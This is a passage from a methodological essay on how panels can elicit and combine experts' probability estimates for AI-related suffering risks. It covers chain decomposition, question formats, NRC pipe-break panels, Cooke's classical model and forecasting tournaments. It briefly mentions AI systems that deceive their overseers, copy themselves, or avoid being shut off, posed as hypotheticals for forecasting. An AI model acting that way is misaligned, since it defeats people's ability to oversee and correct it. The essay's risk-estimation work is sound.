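The probability of the whole chain is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10^-4, or one in 10,000.

A chain like this can include a logic tree. Suppose the expert is undecided between two theories. If AI systems bargain much as human states do, the probability of a threat is 0.09. If they can prove their intentions to one another and rarely need threats, it is 0.01. Weighting the theories equally gives the 0.05 used in the chain. The total is 1.8 × 10^-4 under the first theory and 2 × 10^-5 under the second. A panel should publish both totals, since research on bargaining might show which theory is right.

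If the true value of each of the three factors is three times its estimate, the true product is 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.06, or 0.0027, which is 27 times the estimated product. If each true value is a third of its estimate, the true product is 27 times lower than estimated, or about one in 270,000. Errors that would be modest in a single estimate therefore produce a range whose upper end is 729 times its lower end.

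If three estimates are each too high by a factor of three, their product is too high by a factor of 27. That is an extreme case if the errors are unrelated, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the expert is 90 percent sure that each estimate is right to within a factor of three, and the errors follow independent lognormal distributions, the 90 percent range for the product is a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, in each direction. But one person's errors are seldom unrelated. Someone who overestimates how aggressive AI systems will be will probably overestimate both how often they make threats and how often they carry them out.

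Multiplying best guesses can also understate the mean. If an expert's medians are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, their product is 10^-4, but the mean of the product is about twice that when the errors are independent and about seven times that when they are perfectly correlated.

### Pathways that nobody included

A chain gives the probability of only one route to an outcome. The total probability includes every other route, and people are bad at noticing which ones are missing. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. Those who saw the full diagram gave about 8 percent to "all other problems." Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed and should have given "other" about 47 percent, but gave it only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also failed to account for much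 of what was missing.

The problem is probably worse for s-risks, because nobody has ever seen one happen, while mechanics have repaired many cars. A panel could ask half of its members for the probability of each route separately and the other half for the total. If the second group's total were much higher than the first group's combined estimates, the difference would roughly measure what people fear but can't describe. It might also reflect only vague anxiety, so the panel would need to ask the second group what they had in mind.

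### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each is estimated assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. If a reactor's two backup generators each fail once in 100 attempts, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000 only if the failures are independent. A single flood can stop both. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima disabled nearly all of the plant's emergency diesel generators.

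An invented example shows how large this effect can be for AI. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the world becomes one of ruthless competition, in which each of three steps toward disaster has a probability of 0.5. Otherwise each step has a probability of 0.01. Averaged over both worlds, each step has a probability of 0.0345, and multiplying the three averages gives about 4 × 10^-5. The correct calculation keeps the worlds separate:

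0.05 × 0.5³ + 0.95 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.006

The true probability is about 150 times higher than the product of the averages, and almost all of it comes from the ruthless world.

Carlsmith avoids the formal mistake by making each step conditional on the ones before it, but an expert still has to imagine those conditions properly, which is hard. At the fifth step, the expert must picture a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, rather than estimate how today's governments would respond to today's AI.

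### Chains that become too long

The more steps a chain has, the smaller the product of their probabilities tends to be. Ten steps at 80 percent each give about 11 percent, and ten at 50 percent give about one in 1,000, even though neither 80 nor 50 percent sounds extreme. An analyst who wants a small number can get one by adding steps, even unintentionally.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall. Trump's win the next year doesn't by itself prove the forecast wrong, but the method ignored the fact that a candidate who survives four stages has shown he is stronger than he seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50 percent. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.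 Soares raised a similar objection to Carlsmith's report.

Critics of AI risk can make the opposite complaint, that someone who wants a large number can list dozens of overlapping routes to disaster, give each a probability that sounds cautious, and add them up. A panel can guard against both problems by having two people decompose the same event independently. If one gets 10^-3 from three steps and the other gets 10^-6 from nine, they should find out why the estimates differ before anyone publishes either.

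### When the whole tree might be wrong

A careful tree can still rest on a mistake that none of its branches represents. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let *q* be the probability that the tree gives, *e* the chance that the tree is seriously flawed, and *r* the probability of the disaster if it is. The overall probability is

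p = (1 − e) × q + e × r

Suppose a tree gives 10^-9, there is a 1 percent chance that it is flawed, and the probability of disaster would then be 10^-4. The result is

0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-4 ≈ 10^-6

This is a thousand times higher than the tree's answer. Improving the tree until it gave 10^-12 would barely change the result. Only better evidence that the tree is sound, or that the disaster is unlikely even if the tree is flawed, would lower it.

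Serious scientific work contains such flaws. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

The value of *r* is a guess about what happens when the best available analysis has failed, and anyone free to choose both *e* and *r* could make any imaginary danger look alarming. Although a flaw in the analysis doesn't always mean that the danger is greater, a tree's estimate of 10^-9 can be too high by at most 10^-9 and too low by far more. A reasonable starting point for *r* is the probability that the experts would have given before anyone built the tree.

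Evidence can limit *r* as well. Suppose the volcanic study has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the frequency is 10^-6 if it is, near the top of the critics' range. The correction then raises the mean from 1.5 × 10^-8 to about 2.5 × 10^-8. The change is small because eight eruptions in 1.8 million years make a frequency much above 10^-6 very hard to believe, whatever errors the panel's trees contain.

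No comparable record limits *r* for s-risks, and a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw would be far too low for an analysis of technology that doesn't exist yet. If the invented chain has a 30 percent chance of being seriously flawed, and the outcome has a 1 percent probability when it is, the total probability is about 0.003. That is about 30 times the chain's estimate, and 98 percent of it comes from multiplying those two numbers. A panel would have to elicit both as carefully as any step in the chain and report them beside the result.

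## Getting a number from one expert

Once a panel has defined its event and broken it into parts, an interviewer has to get probabilities from each member. For very unlikely events, the wording of the question can change the answers enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute found this when it asked the public the extinction questions from its tournament.

### One question in two formats

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates through the online research platform Prolific. They answered in percentages, and their median probability was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

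The institute then went back to the same group and showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance." Their median for extinction dropped to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before, and their median for extinction caused by AI dropped to 1 in 30 million.

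Because the institute changed the examples and the answer format together, nobody can tell which change moved the answers. The format alone could have had a large effect, since "1 in X" lets people give answers far below 1 percent without rounding to zero. People also generally perceive a 5 percent chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), so someone who feels that extinction is very unlikely might be comfortable writing 1 percent but not 1 in 100.

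The examples could have worked through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Both medians were close to the 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in which the institute removed the rarest examples. Several respondents then chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger isn't sure whether these people are badly miscalibrated or just want to say that the risk is very low.

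Separating the two explanations would take four groups: percentages with and without examples, and "1 in X" with and without examples. The closest evidence comes from three experiments in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015). Participants estimated the likelihood of unlikely hazards on several scales, including "1 in x" and "x in 100,000," and some saw the probabilities of other risks for comparison. The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates. The comparisons did not weaken that effect, but mainly reduced gross overestimates of rare events. The change of scale and the added examples probably both contributed to the institute's result, but these experiments can't show how much each one did.

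As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. Their answers might shift less than the public's, since many of them already have a figure in mind and more practice with probabilities. But even a shift by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the public's shift on the same question, would lower the AI experts' median from 3 percent to 1 in 20,000.

On other questions, the format does affect AI researchers' answers. In the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some questions asked for the year by which an event had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. Others asked for the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both formats ask for points on the same probability curve, yet the framing affected the answers to every prediction question. Averaging the two versions gave a single curve but didn't show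 which framing is more accurate.

### How people misjudge small probabilities

Most people rarely need to distinguish one chance in 10,000 from one in a million. Karger suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. Survey instructions seldom help with this. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, the instructions described anything below 50 percent as more likely not to happen than to happen, which covers both a 40 percent chance and a chance of one in a billion.

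People also state probabilities to express an attitude. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the probability of extinction at about 15 percent.

An interview can distort an expert's estimate of a small probability. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, note that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. An expert who spends a day discussing digital torture may therefore raise their estimate without learning anything new.

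Watching what people choose doesn't solve this problem. In repeated decisions, people tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are, although they overestimate the same kind of event when asked for a probability. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a similar mismatch between belief and behavior after suicide bombings, when people believed the immediate risk had fallen but behaved more cautiously.

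Some interviewers infer probabilities by asking experts to choose between imaginary lotteries. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that medical specialists who tried this for a model of cancer of the esophagus found many of the lotteries hard to imagine because they involved rare or unethical situations. Lotteries over mass suffering would be even harder to imagine. The doctors also struggled to picture a hundred patients with a particular form of a rare disease. When they marked several probabilities on a plain line from 0 to 1, they seemed to space the marks to look neat.

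Comparing an event with a familiar one can help an expert estimate its probability. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that fatal allergies are probably more common than fatal lightning strikes, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison worked because she knew something about both causes of death, but few people could say whether an AI system is more likely to carry out a threat than lightning is to kill them. Karger stresses that nobody knows whether such comparisons improve estimates on average.

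An interviewer can also make an event seem more likely by naming its parts. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58 percent on average. When other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 percent.

Putting a number beside each part can instead lower the expert's total. People judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every route to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalyzed the original experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of this effect. A list of s-risk routes could therefore push an expert's total up or down, depending on whether it includes probabilities. An interviewer can catch the downward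 error by asking the expert to add up the probabilities of the routes.

### How the NRC questioned its pipe-break panel

In its study of loss-of-coolant accidents, the NRC asked its twelve panelists for ratios comparing how often different kinds of pipe would break, and never asked directly how often a pipe would break. It assumed that specialists could compare two kinds of pipe more easily than they could judge the absolute frequency of a very rare event.

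A ratio has to be applied to a starting frequency, so the panel defined several base cases, each a specific situation that could lead to a break. Four panelists separately calculated frequencies for the piping base cases, using operating records or computer models of how cracks grow. The others questioned the calculations and asked for improvements. Each panelist then judged how accurate the results were and chose one set to apply their ratios to. If the chosen base case had a frequency of one in a million per year, and a panelist thought another pipe would break five times as often, the implied frequency for that pipe was five in a million per year.

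This method relies on anchoring, although the NRC had warned the panelists in training that people often adjust too little from a base case. If the base-case frequency is ten times too high, every estimate that depends on it will also be ten times too high. But the NRC at least made the anchor visible and gave twelve specialists a chance to criticize it. People without a base case still start from some number, which others usually can't inspect.

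For each ratio, panelists gave a middle value, which they thought the truth was as likely to be above as below. They also gave a low value, with a 5 percent chance that the truth was lower, and a high value, with a 5 percent chance that it was higher. Asking for all three prevents a panelist from presenting a rough guess as a precise estimate.

In an earlier trial, NRC staff filled in a questionnaire without an interviewer, and they misunderstood some questions and gave poorer answers as a result. In the full study, panelists prepared answers at their own workplaces and then each spent a day with an interview team. The team included engineers who understood the subject, a specialist in elicitation and two note-takers. Meeting the panelists one at a time kept confident colleagues from swaying them. Panelists could skip questions outside their expertise, and several answered for only one of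 the two reactor types.

They also had to write down their reasons. An interviewer can then notice when someone describes a type of cracking as a growing danger but gives a ratio below one. Panelists could revise their answers at home after the interviews, and again after a group meeting where the staff presented preliminary results and the reasons behind them. Revision lets people correct mistakes, but it also lets them move toward the group for no good reason. A panel on s-risks should keep the original and revised versions of every answer, so that readers can see who changed their answers and why.

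### Correcting for overconfidence

The NRC's training included a test. Panelists and some of the staff gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the answers to questions about the health of American men:

| Question | Ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|
| Number of men aged 65 or over | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Rates of six illnesses among those men | 55 of 90 (61%) |
| Those rates for men aged 45–64, as ratios to the rates for older men | 69 of 96 (72%) |
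| Rates for men under 45, as ratios to the rates for men aged 45–64 | 68 of 96 (71%) |

Overall, 69 percent of the ranges contained the answer. The NRC noted that people did better with ratios than with absolute rates of illness. This only weakly supports its decision to ask for ratios, because the same few people answered all the questions and did best on one that asked for an absolute number.

Overconfidence can make the mean much too low. Suppose an expert's median for some s-risk is one in 10,000, with a 90 percent range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about 2.7 in 10,000. But if such ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time, a true 90 percent range with the same median would run from about one in 390,000 to one in 260. The mean would then be about 12 in 10,000, more than four times as high.

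The NRC made a more limited correction for the pipe-break panel, widening the ranges only of panelists whose ranges were relatively small. It considered the results an improvement because experts are so often overconfident. It also published the uncorrected figures.

But a panelist with a narrow range might know more than the others, in which case the correction discards good information. It also can't detect overconfidence that all the panelists share equally. That is a serious concern for s-risks, because there is no record of past events to show how wide the ranges should be.

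Asking an expert for low and high values before a best estimate probably won't help much. Some interviewers use this order, hoping to keep the expert from fixing on a best estimate. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports an experiment in which people who gave their best estimate last were no more accurate in eight of nine tests, and their ranges were no better calibrated.

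### Checking an expert's answers against one another

An interviewer can check whether an expert's answers about s-risks are consistent with each other, even though nobody can yet check the estimates against the truth. The NRC considers inconsistency the most common cognitive bias, since people who answer many questions can't keep every earlier answer in mind.

Imagine that an expert named Carla gives a probability of 1 in 500 that AI will cause more than 10^12 person-years of severe suffering before 2100. Her other answers might reveal several problems:

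| Carla's other answer | What the interviewer should notice |
|---|---|
| More than 10^10 person-years before 2100: 1 in 1,000 | This broader event includes every case above 10^12, so it can't be less likely |
| More than 10^12 before 2050: 1 in 400 | Anything that happens before 2050 also happens before 2100, so this can't be higher than 1 in 500 |
| Very capable AI before 2100: 80%. More than 10^12 if it exists: 1 in 2,000. More than 10^12 without it: zero | These imply 1 in 2,500, a fifth of her original answer |
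| Digital labor: 1 in 1,000. Threats between AI systems: 1 in 10,000. Cruel rulers: 1 in 10,000 | These add up to 1.2 in 1,000, leaving at least 40% of her total to other routes |

The first three are contradictions. Her probabilities for the routes could be right, but the interviewer should ask what she thinks the other routes are. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, suggested reading such implications back to forecasters and letting them change their answers. The interviewer shouldn't tell Carla which number to change. She might decide that her original 1 in 500 was too low, or that she had misunderstood the question about 10^10.

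The probability of one event is an upper limit on the probability of another only if the first includes every case of the second. Extinction does not include every s-risk, so an expert's estimate for extinction sets no upper limit on their estimate for s-risks.

Asking about several levels of severity can also reveal that forecasters have misunderstood the question. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that the tournament counted humanity as extinct only if the population fell to about 5,000, a loss of 99.99994 percent. He guessed that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99 and 99.99 percent, which would leave 800,000 to 80 million survivors. He recommended asking about intermediate levels of loss.

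Another of the institute's projects shows how to check conditional answers. A group of AI-risk skeptics put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1 percent. They gave a 1 percent chance that an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut off. If that happened, their estimate of the risk would rise to 1 percent. Let *q* be their estimate if it doesn't happen. To be consistent, they need

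0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × q = 0.001

which makes *q* about 0.09 percent. A skeptic who said that the absence of such a finding would cut the risk in half would be contradicting these answers.

These checks can't show whether the numbers are right. If Carla divided every probability in a consistent set of s-risk estimates by 1,000, the broader events would still be at least as likely as the narrower ones.

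### A question sequence for s-risks

An interviewer could combine these lessons as follows:

1. The expert restates the event and sorts several described futures into those that count and those that don't.
2. The expert practices on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, using both answer formats.
3. The expert writes down possible routes to the outcome and reasons for and against each, before seeing anyone's probabilities.
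4. The interviewer asks conditional questions, such as how likely digital workers are to suffer severely if companies use them on a large scale. The expert also estimates how many times likelier one route is than another.
5. For the total, the expert first chooses a power of ten, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then narrows it down. Pinsent suggested this too.
6. The expert compares the answer with events of known probability. Runs of coin tosses make a simple scale: ten heads in a row has a probability of about one in 1,000, twenty about one in a million, and thirty about one in a billion.
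7. A week later, the expert answers again in another format, such as the number of times the event would happen in ten million futures that fit what they know today.
8. The interviewer points out contradictions, and the expert revises the answers and explains each change.

Step 5 uses a logarithmic scale, on which each mark is a tenth of the probability before it. This gives one in a million as much room as one in ten, but a scale that extends to one in ten billion may lead experts to think tiny answers are normal, just as a percentage scale leads them to think the opposite. Since no scale is neutral, the panel could give half its experts a scale and comparison events that stop at one in 100,000, and the other half a set that continues to one in ten billion, with both groups free to answer below their scale. A large difference between the groups would be a sign that the scale had influenced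 the answers, although with only ten experts it could also be chance.

The panel also needs to take care with percentiles. A long enough record would reveal the frequency of pipe breaks, so an expert can give a range for it. But a particular s-risk either happens before 2100 or it doesn't, so "the 95th percentile of its probability" may confuse people. The interviewer could instead ask for the probability under each major theory, or ask how far a year of good research might move the expert's estimate.

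Suppose an expert answers 0.1 percent and, a week later, 5 in ten million, which is 2,000 times lower. After discussion, the expert may settle on one figure, but the panel should still publish both original answers, because the gap between them shows how little the expert's knowledge constrains the number.

Researchers may eventually learn which question formats work best for ordinary rare events. Karger said that early data from a few hundred people, in a study led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, suggested that some formats give more accurate answers than others, though he didn't know whether the result would hold up. He hopes to extend these findings gradually, for example by asking how likely lightning will be to kill a random person 50 years from now. Past deaths would still help answer that question, but new technology could change the rate. S-risks are much further than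 this from anything with a known frequency.

Better questions also can't fix an expert's mistaken argument, so a panel would still need the correction Ord and colleagues proposed. Carla could still be wrong about whether software can suffer even if she answered consistently in both formats, gave an honest range and explained every step.

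## Testing experts on questions with known answers

Nobody can check Carla's estimate for an s-risk, but an interviewer can test her on questions with known answers. If she says she is 90 percent sure of each range she gives and half of them miss the true value, the panel has reason to trust her less. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a scoring system from this idea and called it the classical model. Analysts have since applied it to nuclear safety, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets, and it helped guide decisions during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

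### How the classical model scores an expert

The model depends on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains that these three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answer should fall below the 5th percentile 5 percent of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45 percent of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5 percent of the time.

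The analyst counts how many true answers fell in each interval. Let *M* be the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell in an interval, and *p* the share that should have. The analyst adds up one term for each interval:

D = 2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

*D* is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The expert's statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large. This is the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test, which analysts look up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score of 0.001 means a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly once in 1,000 attempts.

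An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. The analyst sets an overall range for each question, usually wide enough to hold every expert's percentiles and the true answer, plus a margin of 10 percent on each side. If *r* is the fraction of that range that an interval takes up, the expert's information score for the question is

I = Σ p ln(p/r)

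An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The analyst averages *I* over all the seed questions and multiplies the average by the statistical accuracy score to get the expert's weight.

In the last step, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff, which helps make honest answers the best strategy in the long run. The analyst can set the cutoff at a conventional level such as 0.05, or choose the value that gives the panel's combined distribution the best score. The second method typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

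### An invented example with two experts

Dora and Erik answer ten seed questions about percentages. The true answers fall as follows:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Dora | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Erik | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Dora's *D* is 0.89, which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.83, the highest possible score with ten questions. Erik's *D* is 15, which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.0018.

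Erik's ranges are narrower, though. On a typical question, with a scale from 0 to 100, Dora gives 20, 50 and 80 as her percentiles, and Erik gives 30, 50 and 70. Dora's answers have an information score of 0.23, and Erik's have a score of 0.55. If the rest of their answers are similar, Dora's weight is 0.83 × 0.23, or about 0.19, and Erik's is 0.0018 × 0.55, or about 0.001. Dora therefore gets more than 99 percent of the total weight, and a cutoff of 0.05 would remove Erik altogether.

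Suppose Dora then puts the probability of a disaster at one in 10,000 and Erik puts it at one in 100. Weighting their estimates equally gives about one in 200. Weighting them by score gives about 1.5 in 10,000, which is 33 times lower. Using scores from ten questions about other things has therefore changed the panel's answer more than most research could.

Ten questions are also a weak test. If Erik had missed only four times, twice on each side, he would have scored 0.10 and passed the 0.05 cutoff, even though his 90 percent ranges would have held only six of the ten answers. Small accidents can also change the score. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts who give identical answers, except that one gets four medians exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling in the lower interval, so that expert scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83. They advise against reading much into such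 differences in score.

### The record in professional studies

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) collects 33 studies that governments and other clients commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. Each panel had between 4 and 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. They were answering questions from their own fields, so anyone convening a panel on AI should expect many of its members to fail such a test too.

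Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke judged both on the questions that had set the weights. Because that comparison favors performance weighting, they also set the weights using 80 percent of each study's seed questions and compared the two methods on the remaining 20 percent, averaging the results over every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about one in 1,000.

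*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42 of them.

Performance weighting won because its ranges were narrower. Its average statistical accuracy on the test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting, but its higher information scores more than made up for the difference. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy modest, and for many decisions a much narrower range is worth it. It may not be for a rare catastrophe, because the mean depends heavily on the upper end of the range, and mistakenly cutting that end off could make the danger look many times smaller than it is.

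### What critics dispute

Robert Clemen first asked whether the weights work on questions that weren't used to calculate them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the removed question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on more studies and found a significant advantage in their first analysis but none in their second, larger one.

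Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. If one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads, another gives it 20 percent, and half of the tosses come up heads, the two deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50 percent. But if the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The test therefore always gives extra weight to whoever did worst on the missing question. This is a fair objection to Clemen's method, and splitting the questions 80–20 reduces the problem, but with ten seed questions that leaves only two for each test.

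The weights can also depend heavily on the choice of seed questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight with some groups and all of it with others. They conclude that such tests support the method but not any particular set of weights.

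Experts' scores might also differ mostly by luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If experts differ only by luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95 percent of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that the differences between experts might be noise in about a fifth of the studies.

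This is good evidence that people who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others in the same session. It can't show that they do well on the question the panel was convened to answer, because that answer can almost never be checked. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the research supporting it, so tests by people with no stake in it would be especially valuable.

### Why earthquake panels rarely weight by score

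Hanea and Nane acknowledge that part of the field does not consider the classical model appropriate. Seismic hazard studies usually don't use it, and the SSHAC process gives analysts several reasons not to. One is that seed questions measure how well people know the limits of their own knowledge, but SSHAC evaluators need a different skill because they have to weigh models they would not choose themselves.

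Performance weighting can also remove most of the disagreement that a panel is meant to represent. In the 1996 Yucca Mountain study, the ten scientists' mean estimates differed by a factor of 20. If a cutoff had left only one scientist, the hazard estimate could have been anywhere from about a sixth of the regulatory limit to more than three times the limit, so a few seed questions could have determined whether the government had to consider volcanoes.

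By the end of a SSHAC study, the evaluators have debated the same evidence, which weakens the case for trusting one far more than another. Someone who is good at predicting the shaking from ordinary earthquakes may also have no special insight into shaking that a site experiences once in 10,000 years.

Supporters of scoring can answer that equal weights aren't neutral either, since they give Erik, who is overconfident, as much say as Dora. Cooke adds that experts with no weight still influence the study through their written reasons. An AI panel could publish its result with and without performance weights, so it doesn't have to choose between these views in advance. A large difference would be a sign that the result depends on a debatable choice.

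### Possible seed questions about AI

Hanea and Nane prefer seeds that ask for predictions in the same field as the main question. Unpublished data from that field, or predictions in a neighboring one, are acceptable, and existing data from a neighboring field are a last resort. No s-risk has happened, so every seed for an s-risk panel has to come from a neighboring field. Some candidates are:

| Possible seed question | What it would test | Main weakness |
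|---|---|---|
| What will the best score on a named AI benchmark be in six months? | Whether the expert knows how fast AI is improving | Scores on many benchmarks rise together |
| How many new reports will a public database of AI incidents add next quarter? | Whether the expert knows how often AI causes harm | The count depends on who bothers to report |
| How many countries will pass a certain kind of AI law this year? | Whether the expert can predict governments' responses | A law may have little effect on the worst outcomes |
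| In an unpublished experiment, how often did a model deceive the people overseeing it? | Whether the expert understands how AI systems behave | Employees of the company may know the answer |
| In an unpublished dataset of crises between states, what share of threats did leaders carry out? | Whether the expert can judge threats | AI systems may not bargain as human leaders do |

Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more, rather than the traditional eight to ten, balanced across the disciplines involved. They also recommend questions that make experts reason about uncertainty instead of recalling facts. A panel that includes historians and sentience researchers might need separate questions for each discipline, although that would make it hard to compare a historian's score with an engineer's.

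Seed questions about benchmarks cause a particular problem because the test treats each one as separate evidence. Suppose AI improves faster than an expert expected, and the true answers to five of ten questions land above the expert's 95th percentiles while the other five fall in the middle intervals. The expert's statistical accuracy would be below 0.001, but the expert may have made only one mistake, about the overall pace of progress, that affected five answers.

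The format of the seed questions is a further obstacle. Hanea and Nane argue that seed questions should have exactly the same form as the main question, since skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. Seed questions usually ask for a quantity, while an s-risk either happens or doesn't. The main question could instead ask for the number of person-years of severe suffering caused by AI, but an expert who thinks the chance of any such suffering is below 5 percent would have to answer zero for all three percentiles, which wouldn't show how far below 5 percent the expert's estimate is.

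The model would work better on parts of the problem that are ordinary quantities, such as how many AI systems companies will be running in 2035 or how much computing power each will use. A panel could weight experts by their scores for those estimates and weight them equally for the rest.

A panel could also use seed questions that bear more directly on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk, including a concerned group that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and a skeptical group that put it at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. A panel that used these questions might have to wait years to score the experts' answers.

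### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

The persuasion tournament offers an early test of whether accurate forecasters hold particular views on extinction. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?*, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI:

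| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached the observed score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI reached the observed score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI reached the observed score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

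The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, although both groups thought each result would probably not happen. Both were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters were closer to the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, compared with $3.50 from the experts and an actual cost of $7.50. Which group a panel favored would therefore have depended on whether it took its seed questions from AI or green technology. Over all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

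The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore give little reason to move toward either the AI experts' 3 percent estimate for extinction or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The study could have missed a weak relationship, because 38 questions is a small sample and the four AI results probably had a common cause. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

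Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so a rule that always predicted the expected outcome did well. The same rule would also score well on s-risks by giving each one a probability of zero, until one occurred.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

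If the outcome will be known too late to score anyone's forecast, a panel can score forecasts against other forecasters' predictions instead. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work out the truth.

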